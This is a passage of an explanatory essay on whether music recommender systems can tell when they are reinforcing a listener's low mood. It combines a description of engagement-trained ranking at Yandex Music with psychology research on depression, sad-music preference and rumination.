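# Can recommender systems tell when they are reinforcing a user's harmful mood?

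## What a recommender observes and what a mood loop would be

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees or hears, using predictions based on past behaviour. Music services use recommenders to fill the home page, build personal playlists and keep songs playing after an album ends. These systems learn from what people play, and people often play music that suits their mood. This could create a mood loop, in which low mood changes what a person consumes and that content prolongs or deepens the low mood.

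Suppose a listener's relationship has just ended. Every evening for several weeks, she plays slow, sad songs on a streaming service, most of them to the end. The service recommends more songs like these, and she plays those too.

Her listening log could show the same tracks at the same hours with the same few skips whether the songs console her or keep her brooding. If they console her, she hears somebody else describe what she is going through, feels less alone and goes to bed calmer than when she sat down. If they keep her brooding, she goes over the break-up again each evening and feels worse after a month than she did in the first week.

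Both stories are plausible. Taruffi and Koelsch (2014), in *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness*, asked 772 people when they listen to sad music and what it does for them. Emotional distress was by far the most common occasion, with lovesickness or a break-up mentioned in 108 answers. Some people said that the music consoled them or helped them vent, while others said only that it reflected how they felt. In 16 answers, people said they kept sad music for good moods because it perpetuated bad ones.

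He, Chen and Hua (2025), in *Adaptive or maladaptive music-listening coping strategy*, asked 389 students at a Chinese university to recall a break-up and report how they had used music at the time. Students who used music in unhealthy ways, such as to dwell on things or avoid them, tended to report stronger negative emotions about the break-up (r = 0.36). Healthy use, such as relaxing, had no relation to those emotions (r = 0.004). The two scores were also almost unrelated (r = 0.016), so a student could score high on both, and someone listening after a break-up may be using music in both ways at once. The students answered everything in one survey, looking back as far as five years, so a worse break-up may have led to more brooding over music as easily as the reverse. Still, the questionnaire separates the two kinds of use by what the listener wants from the music, which a streaming service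 does not record.

### How a song reaches the listener

Engineers at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, have described how their system handles a request. The catalogue is too large to score in full each time somebody presses play, so the system first collects candidates. *Gryphon* (Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which more than 15 generators proposed 10,000 tracks per request and a preliminary model cut these to 3,000 for the final ranking. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer system that uses one model for the whole process. The model reads up to 8,192 of the user's past listening events and generates candidates from them.

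The model then predicts how this user will respond to each candidate, making separate predictions for different kinds of response. A fixed weighting combines these predictions into one score, and the system orders its recommendations by that score.

The recommender learns to make these predictions from graded examples, in which a like ranks above a play, a play above a skip, and a skip above a dislike. Training uses pairs of tracks that the recommender served close together and that received different grades. If *a* is the score of the better-graded track and *b* the score of the other, the penalty is −log σ(*a* − *b*), where σ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as *a* rises above *b*. (Yandex trains a large "teacher" model this way, and the model that serves users learns to copy its scores.) Suppose the break-up listener plays a ballad and skips the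 dance track that follows it. Whatever her reason for skipping, training then pushes the ballad's score above the dance track's for someone with a history like hers.

Her response also becomes new data. The median time from a listening event to an updated model being in use is 45 minutes, so what she plays at eight can affect the model that picks her songs at nine. The engineers judge the result by engagement, meaning measured use such as plays, listening time and return visits. In a live test on smart speakers, Sona raised total listening time by 6.30% over the system it replaced.

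### What the log contains

Most of this relies on implicit feedback, which a system infers from behaviour, such as finishing a song, without asking the user. For each past event, Sona's input includes the track and artist, the track's length, the share of it that played, whether the user liked it, and two flags for where the request came from. The input has no field for mood, and the smart-speaker stream starts without the user requesting a genre, artist or mood.

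A finished song is weaker evidence than it seems that the user wanted to hear it. The *Sona Technical Report* describes music listening as largely passive, with songs playing while the user does something else. If the break-up listener falls asleep with the speaker on, the log will still show the ballads as completed.

Other services collect a wider range of signals. Spotify builds what it calls a taste profile from what users search for, listen to, skip and save, and also uses their location, device, language and age. *Understanding your data*, Spotify's guide to what users can download about themselves, lists the time each stream ended, the milliseconds played, why the track started (for example, the user picked it or the previous one finished) and why it stopped. The guide also lists searches, transcribed voice commands and written prompts, but not mood. A search for "songs to cry to"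 gives a fairly direct clue to mood, but when a user lets the next track play, the only clue is the track itself.

The data about songs are richer. Sona's description of a track starts from the first 90 seconds of audio and the track's title, artists and tags. Further training then places tracks with similar listening patterns near one another. A model built this way can probably group sad songs together without a label for sadness. If so, it can recommend more of them to the break-up listener without estimating how she feels.

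### Mood, emotion and harm

*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) follows a common distinction in psychology between an emotion, which is a brief, intense response to something specific, and a mood, which is more diffuse, lasts longer and need not be about anything. A listener moved to tears by one line of a song is feeling an emotion, while the flatness she feels all week is a mood.

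Psychologists often describe both with two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from sleepy or calm to alert and activated. *There is no happiness in positive affect* traces how the main versions of this model relate. Sadness is low on both scales. Anxiety is just as unpleasant but high in arousal, as *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* explains, so a measure of valence alone could not distinguish sadness from anxiety.

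Songs can be placed on the same scales. Taruffi and Koelsch looked up acoustic measures for 124 of the instrumental pieces that their respondents had named as sad, and 113 fell in the quarter with low energy and negative valence. Slightly more than half were in a major key, so a minor key is a poor marker of sadness. This suggests that acoustic measures can help sort music by tone, but a song's tone is not the same as the feeling it produces. When asked what sad music usually makes them feel, 76% of respondents chose nostalgia, more than half chose peacefulness, and 44.9% chose sadness.

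Here, a harmful mood is a low mood that lasts or deepens to the person's detriment. Sadness alone does not qualify, and most people would expect several sad weeks after a break-up. Depression is a narrower category. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Depression*, distinguishes it from regular mood changes: a depressive episode lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, often with disturbed sleep, hopelessness or low self-worth. If the listener broods for a month and stops seeing her friends, her mood is harmful even if a doctor would not diagnose depression. A log of her evenings also contains very little about the rest of her day, which the clinical definition depends on.

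### The four premises

The worry that a recommender is reinforcing a harmful mood breaks down into four claims:

1. Low mood shifts a person's choices towards sad content.
2. Such content sometimes prolongs low mood.
3. The recommender supplies more of it than the person would otherwise have heard.
4. The resulting mood shapes the next choice.

Some direct evidence supports the idea that people in a low mood choose sad content. In Taruffi and Koelsch's survey, 54.4% of respondents rated the statement that they like sad music when sad in the upper part of the scale, compared with 32.7% for liking sad music in a positive mood. However, these are self-reports of what people like, and many respondents did not report this pattern.

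Sad content sometimes prolongs low mood, but not always. *Extreme Metal Music and Anger Processing* summarises studies in which sad music helped people work through their sadness and feel better, and others in which it left them more depressed, perhaps because they used it to ruminate, or dwell repeatedly and passively on negative thoughts and feelings. If sad music helps some people and harms others, or affects the same person differently at different times, an average effect near zero could hide real harm.

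Extra supply is the only one of the four claims that is about the recommender, and it depends on what the listener would have heard without recommendations. Suppose she hears twenty sad songs in an evening. Without recommendations, she might have put one album on repeat and heard eighteen, in which case the service added two. Or she might have heard five and gone to bed, in which case it added fifteen. The log records only the twenty songs she did hear. It is a serious possibility that she would have heard almost as many anyway, because people often return to familiar tracks whether or not software suggests them.

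Finally, the resulting mood has to affect what the user chooses next. Otherwise the user may have one or more bad evenings, but there is no loop. The effect could also limit the cycle, since a listener who feels worse after an hour of ballads may switch to something cheerful or stop listening.

The strength of a feedback loop is roughly the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. A mood loop can also exist without a recommender. Someone playing their own records can choose sad music in a low mood, feel worse as a result and choose it again. Evidence of this cycle among a platform's users would therefore not show that the platform's recommendations contributed to it.

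### Three questions inside "can it tell"

Whether a recommender can "tell" that it is reinforcing a harmful mood depends on what anyone could infer from its data. This involves three separate inferences, and getting one right does not guarantee the others.

*Can it infer the present mood?* The system would have to estimate how the listener feels at a given moment. Playing sad songs is some evidence of a sad mood, but people also play them while driving or working, to get to sleep, or because they find them beautiful. This is the most tractable of the three questions because researchers can check an estimate by asking the listener. Even so, systems built around mood are rare. Out of 207 papers, Hasan and Bunescu list only seven as representative of mood-aware recommendation. One of the best-known systems, Flow Moods on the streaming service Deezer, has users pick a mood from six options.

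A recommender that correctly identifies a user's mood could still reinforce it. In the general design that Hasan and Bunescu describe, the system uses its estimate of the mood to re-rank items after the main model has scored them, favouring items that align with the user's current state or long-term tendencies. If such a system correctly identified the break-up listener as sad, it could well recommend more sad songs to her.

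*Can it infer that the mood is harmful?* The two stories about the listener give different answers, and a single evening cannot show which story is true. The answer depends on how she does over weeks and whether the low mood is making her life worse. Her own reports are necessary evidence but may not be enough. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that emotional harm from recommenders can build up over many items, none of them harmful alone, and that people do not always recognise it while it is happening. They conclude that reports made at the time are not enough by themselves to test whether a detector is right. Their main example is self-harm content in teenagers' feeds, which is very different from sad songs, but the measurement problem is the same. Their argument also raises a difficulty, because a platform that discounts users' reports has to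 rely on somebody else's judgement instead.

Even a perfect, continuous record of the listener's mood would leave open whether the system could infer that its own recommendations contribute to it. If her mood sinks as the share of sad songs rises, the songs may be lowering her mood, her low mood may be leading her to choose them, or a phone call from her former partner may be causing both. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) argues that most existing systems assume the valence of content correlates with the user's mood, without separating out what causes the mood to change, and so may overexpose users to emotional content and make things worse. This is an argument about design, and the example of the break-up listener shows why it is plausible.

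On this last question, a platform has one advantage over an outside psychologist: it controls what it serves, so it can vary recommendations at random and ask people how they feel afterwards. Such an experiment could show that a certain way of ranking songs lowers mood on average among thousands of users, even if nobody could tell from the log whether the break-up listener was one of those whose mood it lowered.

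## Choosing music to match a mood or to change it

A mood loop can form only if low mood draws people towards sad content. Psychologists call this mood-congruent choice, which means choosing content whose emotional tone matches one's mood. They often contrast it with mood repair, which means doing something to feel better. The two can overlap, because mood-congruent choice is defined by the content and mood repair by the person's reason for choosing it. If the break-up listener plays a slow ballad because it soothes her, she is doing both.

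### Mood management theory

Mood management theory, the best-known theory of how mood affects media choices, assumes that people are trying to feel better. Dolf Zillmann, a communication researcher, set it out in 1988. Knobloch (2003), in *Mood Adjustment via Mass Communication*, quotes a later version that makes three predictions. People who are unpleasantly bored will choose media that raise their arousal, and people who are unpleasantly agitated will choose media that lower it. Whatever their arousal, people will prefer media more pleasant than their current mood. When they feel bad, they will avoid media closely related to that feeling.

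According to the encyclopedia article *Mood Effects and Media Exposure*, many studies support the theory. In one of the best known, the "digital jukebox" experiment of 2002, Silvia Knobloch and Zillmann put people into good, neutral or bad moods and then let them choose freely among pop songs on a computer. People in a bad mood spent longer listening to energetic, joyful songs than people in a good mood did.

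On this theory, the break-up listener should be playing something cheerful that has nothing to do with love. She is doing the opposite, and so were many of the people in Taruffi and Koelsch's survey, who most often turned to sad music when they were distressed. Zillmann answered by allowing for a longer time frame. Men who have been provoked, for example, may choose aggressive programmes to stay angry until they can retaliate, which they will enjoy. Knobloch objects that nearly all purposeful behaviour can count as seeking pleasure at some point. This seems right, because if a month of sad songs can count as pursuing an eventual good mood, it is hard to see what choice of music would count against the theory.

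Knobloch proposes instead that people often aim for a mood that suits what they are about to do, which she calls mood adjustment. In her experiment, 64 students did a short task and expected to continue it after a wait. The task was either a playful game or a serious assignment, and it ran either briskly or tediously. While they waited, they could play chart songs that other students had rated for energy and joyfulness, and software recorded what they played. Their listening fitted mood management early in the wait, then shifted to suit the task as it approached. So the same person could choose music for two different reasons within one short session.

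Expecting company can also affect what people choose. Erber, Wegner and Therriault (1996), in *On Being Cool and Collected*, used music to make people happy or sad and then let them choose news stories. People who expected to do the next task alone chose positive and negative stories equally. Those who expected to work with another participant preferred stories opposite to their mood, apparently to even out their mood beforehand. Someone alone at home has less reason to do this.

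These findings limit the scope of mood management theory more than they refute it. In *A case for an integrative view on affect regulation through media usage*, Schramm and Wirth accept that the theory reliably predicts what people do when seeking pleasure, but argue that it leaves out much of how people regulate their feelings.

Sad people do not always want sad music. In *Re-exploring the influence of sad mood on music preference*, Friedman, Gordis and Förster (2012) made some participants sad and compared their preferences with those of people in other moods. The sad participants were less interested in happy music than the others, but no more interested in sad music. They did not expect happy music to help, partly because listening to it while sad felt wrong. *How current mood state influences song selection behaviors* reports two experiments with participants in happy, neutral, sad and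 angry moods. Overall, participants rated positive songs as more desirable than negative ones.

A mood that an experimenter creates in a few minutes is a poor stand-in for the mood after a break-up, let alone for depression. Still, Friedman and colleagues' result suggests that people who choose sad music when the only alternative is happy music may just be avoiding the happy music. Later research repeatedly raises the same possibility.

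### A wish for sadness

*Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (Millgram, Joormann and colleagues, 2015) makes the strongest case that some people choose sad content to stay sad. The researchers ran three experiments comparing students with and without depression, using clinical interviews to confirm who was depressed.

In the music experiment, 65 women heard 30-second extracts from six instrumental pieces. Two were sad (one was Samuel Barber's *Adagio for Strings*), two neutral and two happy. Each woman then chose one to hear more of. Of the depressed women, 62% chose a sad piece, compared with 24% of the others.

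In another experiment, participants saw pictures for two seconds each and could then press one key to see the picture again or another to see a black screen. Depressed women chose to see an average of 5.4 of the ten sad pictures again, compared with 3.6 for the other women. Both groups chose to see nearly all the happy ones again. So the depressed women did not avoid happy content when they could choose both kinds, rather than having to pick one as in the music experiment.

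In the remaining experiment, Millgram and colleagues came closest to asking people which way they want their feelings to go. They taught 61 students to strengthen or weaken their reaction to a picture by thinking about it differently. The students then saw sad and happy pictures and chose which to do for each one. Depressed students chose to strengthen their reaction to sad pictures 58% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. Both groups were about equally good at changing their reactions in the direction they had chosen, so the difference was in what they chose to do.

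Millgram and colleagues concluded that depressed people try to maintain or increase their sadness. They suggested that depressed people might do this because sadness is familiar and fits how they see themselves, or because they believe they deserve to feel sad.

Their own data suggest that any such wish is weak in absolute terms. When asked how much they generally wanted to feel sad, on a scale from 1 to 7, the depressed women in the picture experiment averaged 2.07 and the others 1.40. The depressed women said they wanted to feel happy almost as much as the others did, with averages of 6.36 and 6.83.

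When the researchers adjusted for how sad and happy the women felt at the time, depressed women still favoured sad over happy music more than the other women did, but the difference for sad over neutral music was no longer statistically significant. With 65 people, this loss of significance is only weak evidence against a difference. Still, the firmest finding is the preference for sad over happy music, which a dislike of happy music would also produce.

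The experiment on changing reactions is harder to dismiss, because slow tempo and soothing strings cannot affect a choice about a photograph. But participants chose whether to strengthen their reaction to a sad picture, which is not quite the same as choosing to be sad. Some may have felt that a sad scene deserved a serious response.

### A wish for calm

In *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?* (2019), Yoon, Verona and colleagues repeated the music experiment with the same six pieces and added a question about why participants chose the piece they did. They recruited 38 women with major depression and 38 healthy women, all students.

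The preference for sad music replicated, with 21 depressed women but only 5 healthy women choosing a sad piece as their favourite. The published odds ratios imply that 9 depressed and 29 healthy women picked a happy one. But 13 of the 21 depressed women gave reasons related to the sad piece being calming, relaxing or soothing. One said it was easy to study or relax to. Only three gave reasons related to negative emotion, such as the piece sounding dark or making the listener pensive. Three of the five healthy women who picked sad music also mentioned calm or relaxation.

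People do not always know why they chose something, and they may find it awkward to tell a researcher that they wanted to feel sad. But their answers do show that sad music has an appeal that Millgram and colleagues had not measured. Sad pieces also tend to be slow and quiet, so people could be choosing them for their tempo or volume rather than their sadness.

Yoon and colleagues also report that the depressed women felt happier and less sad with their chosen piece than they had at the start. This would be a serious problem for the idea that they were trying to stay sad, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

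- The average covers all 38 depressed women, including the 17 who had picked a neutral or happy piece.
- The starting measurement followed a clinical interview and questionnaires about depression and anxiety, which may have lowered their mood.
- The first rating was of the woman's current feelings, while the later one was of how much happiness and sadness she experienced in response to the extract. A very sad person can truthfully answer that a piece of music made her only slightly sad.

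To separate sadness from energy, the researchers ran a second task with ten-second clips of film music. The clips were happy, sad or frightening, with high-energy and low-energy versions of each, plus some neutral ones. Participants heard 84 pairs and chose the clip in each that they would rather hear again. Overall, depressed women chose more low-energy clips, more sad clips and fewer happy clips than healthy women did. They showed no particular preference for frightening music, so this was not a general preference for unpleasant emotion.

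When choosing between low-energy sad clips and high-energy happy ones, depressed women chose the sad music 47% of the time and healthy women 14%. When the happy clips were also low in energy, the figures were 43% and 20%. The gap narrowed but remained, so energy was not all that mattered. But when the sad clip was high in energy, the two groups did not differ reliably, which would be surprising if depressed women simply wanted sad music.

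The participants' ratings of the clips make both results harder to interpret. They rated the "low-energy" happy clips 2.7 for energy on a scale from 0 to 8 and the low-energy sad clips only 1.8, so a person seeking calm still had some reason to prefer the sad ones. The "high-energy" sad clips scored just 1.8 for both sadness and happiness, so a person seeking sadness had little reason to choose them. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully match the clips, because sad music is naturally low in energy. Anyone trying to separate the two motives using ordinary songs would face the same problem.

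The women's anxiety scores give some further support to the explanation that sad music appealed to the depressed group because it was calm. The depressed women scored an average of 26.3 on a standard anxiety questionnaire, compared with 6.0 for the healthy women. When the researchers adjusted for anxiety, the groups still differed in their preference for low-energy music, but the difference over happy, sad and frightening music fell just short of significance. Anxious people have an obvious reason to want quiet music, and mood management theory predicts that agitated people will seek out calming media. The theory has more trouble explaining why the music they choose would also be sad.

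### Sad music against calm music

Neither experiment offered music that was clearly calm and pleasant. Mizrahi Lakan, Millgram and Tamir included such music in *Desired Sadness, Happiness, Fear and Calmness in Depression*, a reply to Yoon and colleagues. They asked 36 depressed and 36 non-depressed students to choose between two clips at a time, drawn from sad, happy, fearful and calm music. They had predicted that depressed students would choose sad clips over all the others.

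Depressed students instead chose calm clips most often, in 72% of the pairs that included one. They still chose sad clips more often than the other students did (51% against 38%), as in the earlier experiments.

| Choice | Depressed students | Non-depressed students |
|---|---|---|
| Sad over happy | 56% | 30% |
| Sad over fearful | 66% | 55% |
| Sad over calm | 33% | 28% |
| Happy over calm | 26% | 45% |
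| Happy over fearful | 44% | 74% |
| Calm over fearful | 74% | 70% |

Given a choice between calm and sad music, depressed students chose calm music two times out of three, and the small difference from the other students could easily be chance. Every large gap between the groups in the table involves happy clips, and nearly two-thirds of the overall difference in choosing sad music comes from pairs of sad and happy clips. On this evidence, depressed listeners differ from others mainly in choosing happy music less often.

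A wish for calm explains only part of this. Happy and fearful clips were about equally arousing, yet depressed students chose happy clips over fearful ones far less often than the others. One possible reason is that happy music cheers them up less. Asked how happy the happy clips made them feel, on a scale from 1 to 9, depressed students gave an average of 4.91 and the others 6.75. Another possible reason is that happy music feels inappropriate to them, as it did to Friedman and colleagues' sad participants.

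Mizrahi Lakan and colleagues still think that depressed people have a somewhat stronger wish for sadness. When asked directly, their depressed students rated this wish 1.97 out of 7, compared with 1.25 for the others, and people who said they wanted more sadness chose more sad clips (a correlation of 0.44). A wish for calm cannot easily explain the direct ratings. But both groups rated their wish for calm above 6, and both wanted sadness very little. The small difference between them does not show that depressed people generally try to stay sad.

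### Familiarity

Sadness may appeal to some depressed people because it is familiar. According to self-verification theory in psychology, people prefer experiences that confirm how they already see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. Cheerful music may feel false to someone who thinks of herself as a sad person.

Arens and Stangier (2020), in *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, tested this with 50 patients from a depression clinic in Frankfurt and 50 people without depression. They used the same six pieces as before, and 51% of the patients chose a sad one, compared with 32% of the others. The participants were about 41 on average and included many men, whereas the music experiments by Millgram and Yoon used only female students. Including men is an advantage, since Knobloch-Westerwick (2006) argues that social norms lead men and women to use media differently to regulate their moods.

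Participants then rated two possible reasons for their choice: that the music "made me feel good" and that it "made me feel like myself". Among those who had chosen sad music, patients leaned towards feeling like themselves, and the other participants towards feeling good. Patients who chose happy music leaned towards feeling good, so pleasure still mattered to them.

This is the best evidence for familiarity as a motive, but it does not rule out calm. Neither statement mentioned calm or relaxation, and a patient could find a piece soothing without agreeing that it made her feel good. Arens and Stangier suggest that the women in Yoon's study may have found sad music calming because it confirmed their view of themselves, without their being aware of it. That is possible, but their experiment could not test it. They also asked whether sadness in general can make a person feel calm, good or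 alive, and the patients agreed about as much as the other participants did.

People may also choose a sad song because they already know it. Two of the 21 depressed women who chose sad music in Yoon's study mentioned that they had heard the piece before or that it resembled what they usually listened to. This motive is probably much stronger on a streaming service, where people have years of favourites to return to. The break-up listener may be playing a sad album because she has loved it since she was sixteen.

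### Company in grief

People without depression have said that sad music acted like a supportive friend when they were feeling down, according to other research mentioned in a British Psychological Society article on Yoon's study. In *On a Blue Note*, Wilhelm, Gillis and colleagues asked 148 people with depression and 146 without it why they listened to music. Those with depression were more likely to say they used it to match or reflect their mood. Feeling understood is one of several reasons to want music that matches a mood.

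Granot, Spitz and colleagues (2021), in *Help! I Need Somebody*, surveyed 5,619 people in 11 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic about how well ten kinds of activity had helped them cope. Music ranked first for enjoyment, venting negative emotions and connecting with oneself, and second, after socialising, for creating a sense of togetherness. The questionnaire's introduction said the research was especially about music, which may have attracted enthusiasts and inflated music's ratings. The survey also counted singing and playing, not just listening. It supports the general idea that music can ease loneliness, but provides little evidence on whether sad songs do this better than others.

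The laboratory experiments are nearly useless on this question because they used only instrumental music. The break-up listener relies largely on the lyrics to hear somebody else describe what she is going through. Of the 21 depressed women in Yoon's study who explained why they chose sad music, one said she could imagine the person playing it, and none came closer to describing company. More of them might well have done so if the choices had included a singer whose partner had just left.

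A wish for company in grief could also explain why people want songs about the thing hurting them, even though mood management theory predicts they would avoid such songs. A wish for calm does not explain this, since an instrumental piece with no subject could be just as calming.

### Choices in daily life

Yoon (2020), in *Depression, Music Choice, and Affective Outcomes in Daily Life*, studied the question outside the laboratory. Yoon followed 77 people, 39 with clinical depression, and later published the study with Jonathan Rottenberg. It used three days of experience sampling, in which people answer brief questions during daily life. Participants picked a song from a set library of happy and sad songs and rated their feelings before and after hearing it. Yoon also analysed seven days of what they had freely chosen to play on Spotify.

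People without depression preferred the happy songs in the library, while depressed people preferred neither the happy nor the sad ones. On Spotify, depressed people's favourite songs had a slower tempo. When participants explained why they listened to music while sad, neither group said they wanted excitement or exuberance.

The most informative result is that both groups felt more relaxed and less happy after sad songs, with no difference between the groups. Whether the songs improved people's moods therefore depends on which feeling a researcher measures. A listener who wanted to settle down before bed got what she wanted but also became less happy, and a researcher who measured only one of these feelings would miss the change in the other.

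This casts further doubt on the laboratory finding that depressed women felt happier with their chosen music. The daily-life measurements are more convincing because they compare feelings before and after specific sad songs. They still don't prove that the songs caused the change, since people picked the songs themselves and might have become calmer and less happy anyway. The library had only happy and sad songs, so the study cannot show how many people would have preferred something calm and pleasant.

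The psychiatrist Scott Alexander rejects the calming explanation on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2024). He argues that sad music makes depressed people feel worse, and that happy music would make them feel better but they will not listen to it. He sees this as part of a wider pattern in which depressed people lower their mood by sitting in dark rooms, avoiding their friends and dwelling on their faults.

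Yoon's finding that people were less happy after sad songs supports part of this. The wider pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because dark rooms and cancelled plans are also quiet and undemanding, so an exhausted or anxious person would choose them too. And if a choice leaves someone sadder, that does not show that they wanted to be sad.

### Why the choice does not reveal the goal

A wish for calm probably explains more of the choices in these experiments than a wish for sadness does. The main evidence is that depressed people chose calm music over sad music when they could choose between them. Familiarity has some direct support as a motive, while the wish for company has hardly been tested properly. A favourite sad album can be soothing, familiar and good company all at once, and the listener may not be able to say which mattered most.

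People may choose some music without an emotional goal. *Mood Management Across Affective States* describes three experiments in which happy people, more than sad or neutral ones, based their choice of activity on how it would make them feel. If this holds for music, sad people's choices are weaker evidence of how they want to feel than happy people's are.

The difficulty for anyone looking only at choices can be put in terms of probability. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a listener is after calm or sadness. After seeing her play a sad song, the observer should update as follows:

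odds of calm against sadness, after the choice = odds before the choice × P(sad song | wants calm) / P(sad song | wants sadness)

If people who want calm and people who want sadness are equally likely to play the song, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Watching her make the same choice for thirty evenings doesn't help, because each evening multiplies the odds by 1 again. The observer learns something only when the two goals would lead to different choices. They would if she had to choose between sad and calm clips, but mostly not if the choice were between sad and happy ones.

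On a streaming service, the listener does not control the options. *Revisiting the Digital Jukebox in Daily Life* notes that what people play reflects both their own selections and personalised recommendations. When the break-up listener finishes a ballad and skips the dance track after it, she has chosen between sad and happy music. She could be doing this because she wants calm, sadness, familiarity or company, or merely because she finds dance music unbearable this week. She does prefer the ballad, as the recommender's training assumes. But a slow, warm song with no sadness in it might have suited her better than either, and the service can infer very little about a song it did not play from her response to these two.

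## When sad music feeds rumination and when it consoles

Even if the break-up listener could explain why she plays sad songs, her explanation would not show how they affect her. She may play them for company and end up going over the relationship for another hour, or play them to wallow and find after three songs that she has had enough. Researchers who study this difference have mostly looked at whether the listener ruminates.

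### Rumination, brooding and reflection

Rumination is usually defined, following the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and her colleagues, as a response to distress in which a person passively focuses on the symptoms of the distress and on its possible causes and consequences. Thinking about the break-up to decide whether to move out of the flat is problem-solving, but the listener is ruminating if she asks herself every night why this always happens to her and gets no further.

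Thinking about one's own unhappiness can also be useful, so psychologists separate brooding from reflection. Brooding is passive, often self-critical dwelling on how far things fall short of how they should be. Reflection is a deliberate attempt to understand oneself. Most music studies measure the two with Trapnell and Campbell's (1999) Rumination-Reflection Questionnaire, which uses "rumination" for the harmful kind. One of its rumination items is "Sometimes it is hard for me to shut off thoughts about myself." Kinghorn (2021) explains in *Mood, Music Choices, and the Emotional Outcomes of Music Listening* that high rumination scores go with neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), while high reflection scores go with curiosity and openness to experience. The two traits are largely independent, so one person can be high in both.

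A questionnaire like this measures trait rumination, a person's general tendency to ruminate. People also ruminate at particular moments, and experimenters can induce this by asking participants to think for eight minutes about the meanings, causes and consequences of their feelings. In the experiments Kinghorn reviews, this made low moods worse but had much less effect on people in neutral or good moods. People who ruminated in a low mood also recalled more bad memories and felt less motivated to try the solutions they had to their problems.

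If a sad song sets off rumination in someone who already feels low, she will probably feel worse. It is less clear how often sad songs set off rumination, and in whom.

### The Healthy-Unhealthy Music Scale

Saarikallio, Gold and McFerran published the Healthy-Unhealthy Music Scale in 2015 to identify young people whose use of music suggests a risk of depression. Five of its 13 statements describe healthy uses, such as relaxing with music or connecting with other people through it. The other eight describe unhealthy uses, such as getting stuck in bad memories while listening, or repeatedly playing songs even though they make one feel worse.

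The researchers drew their first statements from earlier studies and interviews with adolescents. They tested these on 44 adolescents, 15 of whom had a diagnosis of depression, then gave a longer version to 187 students. They sorted the statements partly by how they correlated with depression, so some of the scale's relationship with depression is built in. In several of the statements about unhealthy music use, respondents also report directly whether music makes them feel bad.

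*Group Rumination* (Garrido, Eerola and McFerran, 2017) surveyed 697 people with the finished scale, recruiting them through mental health and depression websites. Unhealthy use correlated fairly strongly with symptoms of depression (r = 0.47) and equally strongly with anxiety. Healthy use had almost no relation to depression (r = −0.03), but people who scored higher on it were more likely to report that their chosen music helped when they were sad (r = 0.24). Healthy and unhealthy use scores were nearly unrelated, as in He and colleagues' survey about break-ups.

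The scale therefore "predicts" depression only in the sense that knowing one score improves a guess about the other. Everyone took the survey only once, so it cannot show that unhealthy listening comes before depression. A depressed person may well get stuck in bad memories with or without music.

Trait rumination correlated weakly with unhealthy use of music (r = 0.24) and somewhat more strongly with a separate set of questions about ruminating to music (r = 0.38). Many people who brood a lot evidently don't brood much while listening to music.

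### Sad songs in experiments

The best-known evidence of harm is Garrido and Schubert's *Music and People With Tendencies to Depression* (2015). They asked 175 university students to find and listen to a piece on YouTube that made them sad, and measured their depressed mood before and after. High ruminators became significantly more depressed. They also liked sad music more than low ruminators did.

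Kinghorn reports that in the full study, depression scores rose among low ruminators as well, although the effect differed between the groups. High ruminators also gave higher ratings to both the possible benefits and the possible harms of sad music, which makes it hard to say that they had simply failed to notice what the music did to them.

Larwood and Dingle (2021), whose experiment Kinghorn also describes, asked 386 participants to name a song likely to sadden them, then had them watch a sad video and listen to the song for three minutes. Their sadness rose after the video and again after the song, and the increase was larger in people who tended to ruminate. But trait rumination no longer made a significant difference when the researchers added measures of how the song had affected people, such as by bringing back memories or passing on the emotion it expressed. One reading is that rumination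 works through these effects, with people who ruminate more being more likely to find that a song brings back something painful.

In both experiments, people were asked to choose music that would make them sad, and it did. This is a fair test of whether sad music can lower mood, but a poor guide to what people choose to play on their own. Larwood and Dingle's participants generally said they were unlikely to play their song when they felt sad.

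The longest experiment lasted four weeks. Kinghorn reports that a team led by Garrido gave 83 students a playlist of six sad songs and 94 students a playlist of seven happy ones, and asked them all to listen at least twice a week and keep a diary. After individual sessions with the sad playlist, high ruminators were in worse moods than low ruminators. There was no such difference after the happy playlist. Some students wrote that the sad songs brought back bad memories, which they began to dwell on if they were already low, and that this sometimes led them to play more sad music.

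These students described a mood loop. Yet when the team compared mood at the start and end of the four weeks, it found no significant change with either playlist, whatever the students' rumination scores. The team compared the top and bottom quarters on rumination, so perhaps 20 high ruminators had the sad playlist, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students also had only two sessions a week, while the break-up listener listens every evening. Still, this is the only one of these experiments that lasted long enough to check whether a run of worse evenings adds up to a worse month, and it found no clear sign of that.

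### Ruminating in company

Garrido and colleagues' survey was mainly about whether friends protect each other when they listen to music together, for example by offering comfort or changing the subject. The answers fell into two clusters. One was about playing happy or inspiring songs, talking about favourite bands and feeling good afterwards. The other, which the researchers called group rumination, was about playing the same sad songs repeatedly, talking about sad things and feeling depressed afterwards.

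The 313 people with at least mild depression scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on group rumination than the 301 without it. The gap was 0.8 for ruminating with music in general. In a statistical model, this general habit accounted for about half of the link between depression and group rumination. People seem to bring the habit to groups more than they develop it there.

The survey is weaker evidence that listening with friends causes harm. One of the three group rumination items is "Listening to music with my friends sometimes makes me feel depressed", so the scale partly measures the harm itself. People who scored high on group rumination also tended to score high on the cheerful kind of group listening (r = 0.48), which suggests that some of them simply listen with friends a lot. After the researchers adjusted for the other measures, higher group rumination was associated with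 *better* effects from the music people chose when sad. Garrido and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggest that people whose group listening goes badly may do better listening alone. That is possible, but adjusting for so many overlapping measures can also produce odd results like this one.

### Two weeks of ordinary listening

Kinghorn tested the same idea in daily life. She recruited 157 people in Canada and the United States, most of them under 25, who installed an app that detected when music was playing on their phones. The app prompted them to report their mood when they started listening and again five minutes later if the music was still on. They also rated how positive or negative the music was. Over two weeks they completed 1,236 reports. Kinghorn had rumination scores for 101 participants, who completed 796 of the reports.

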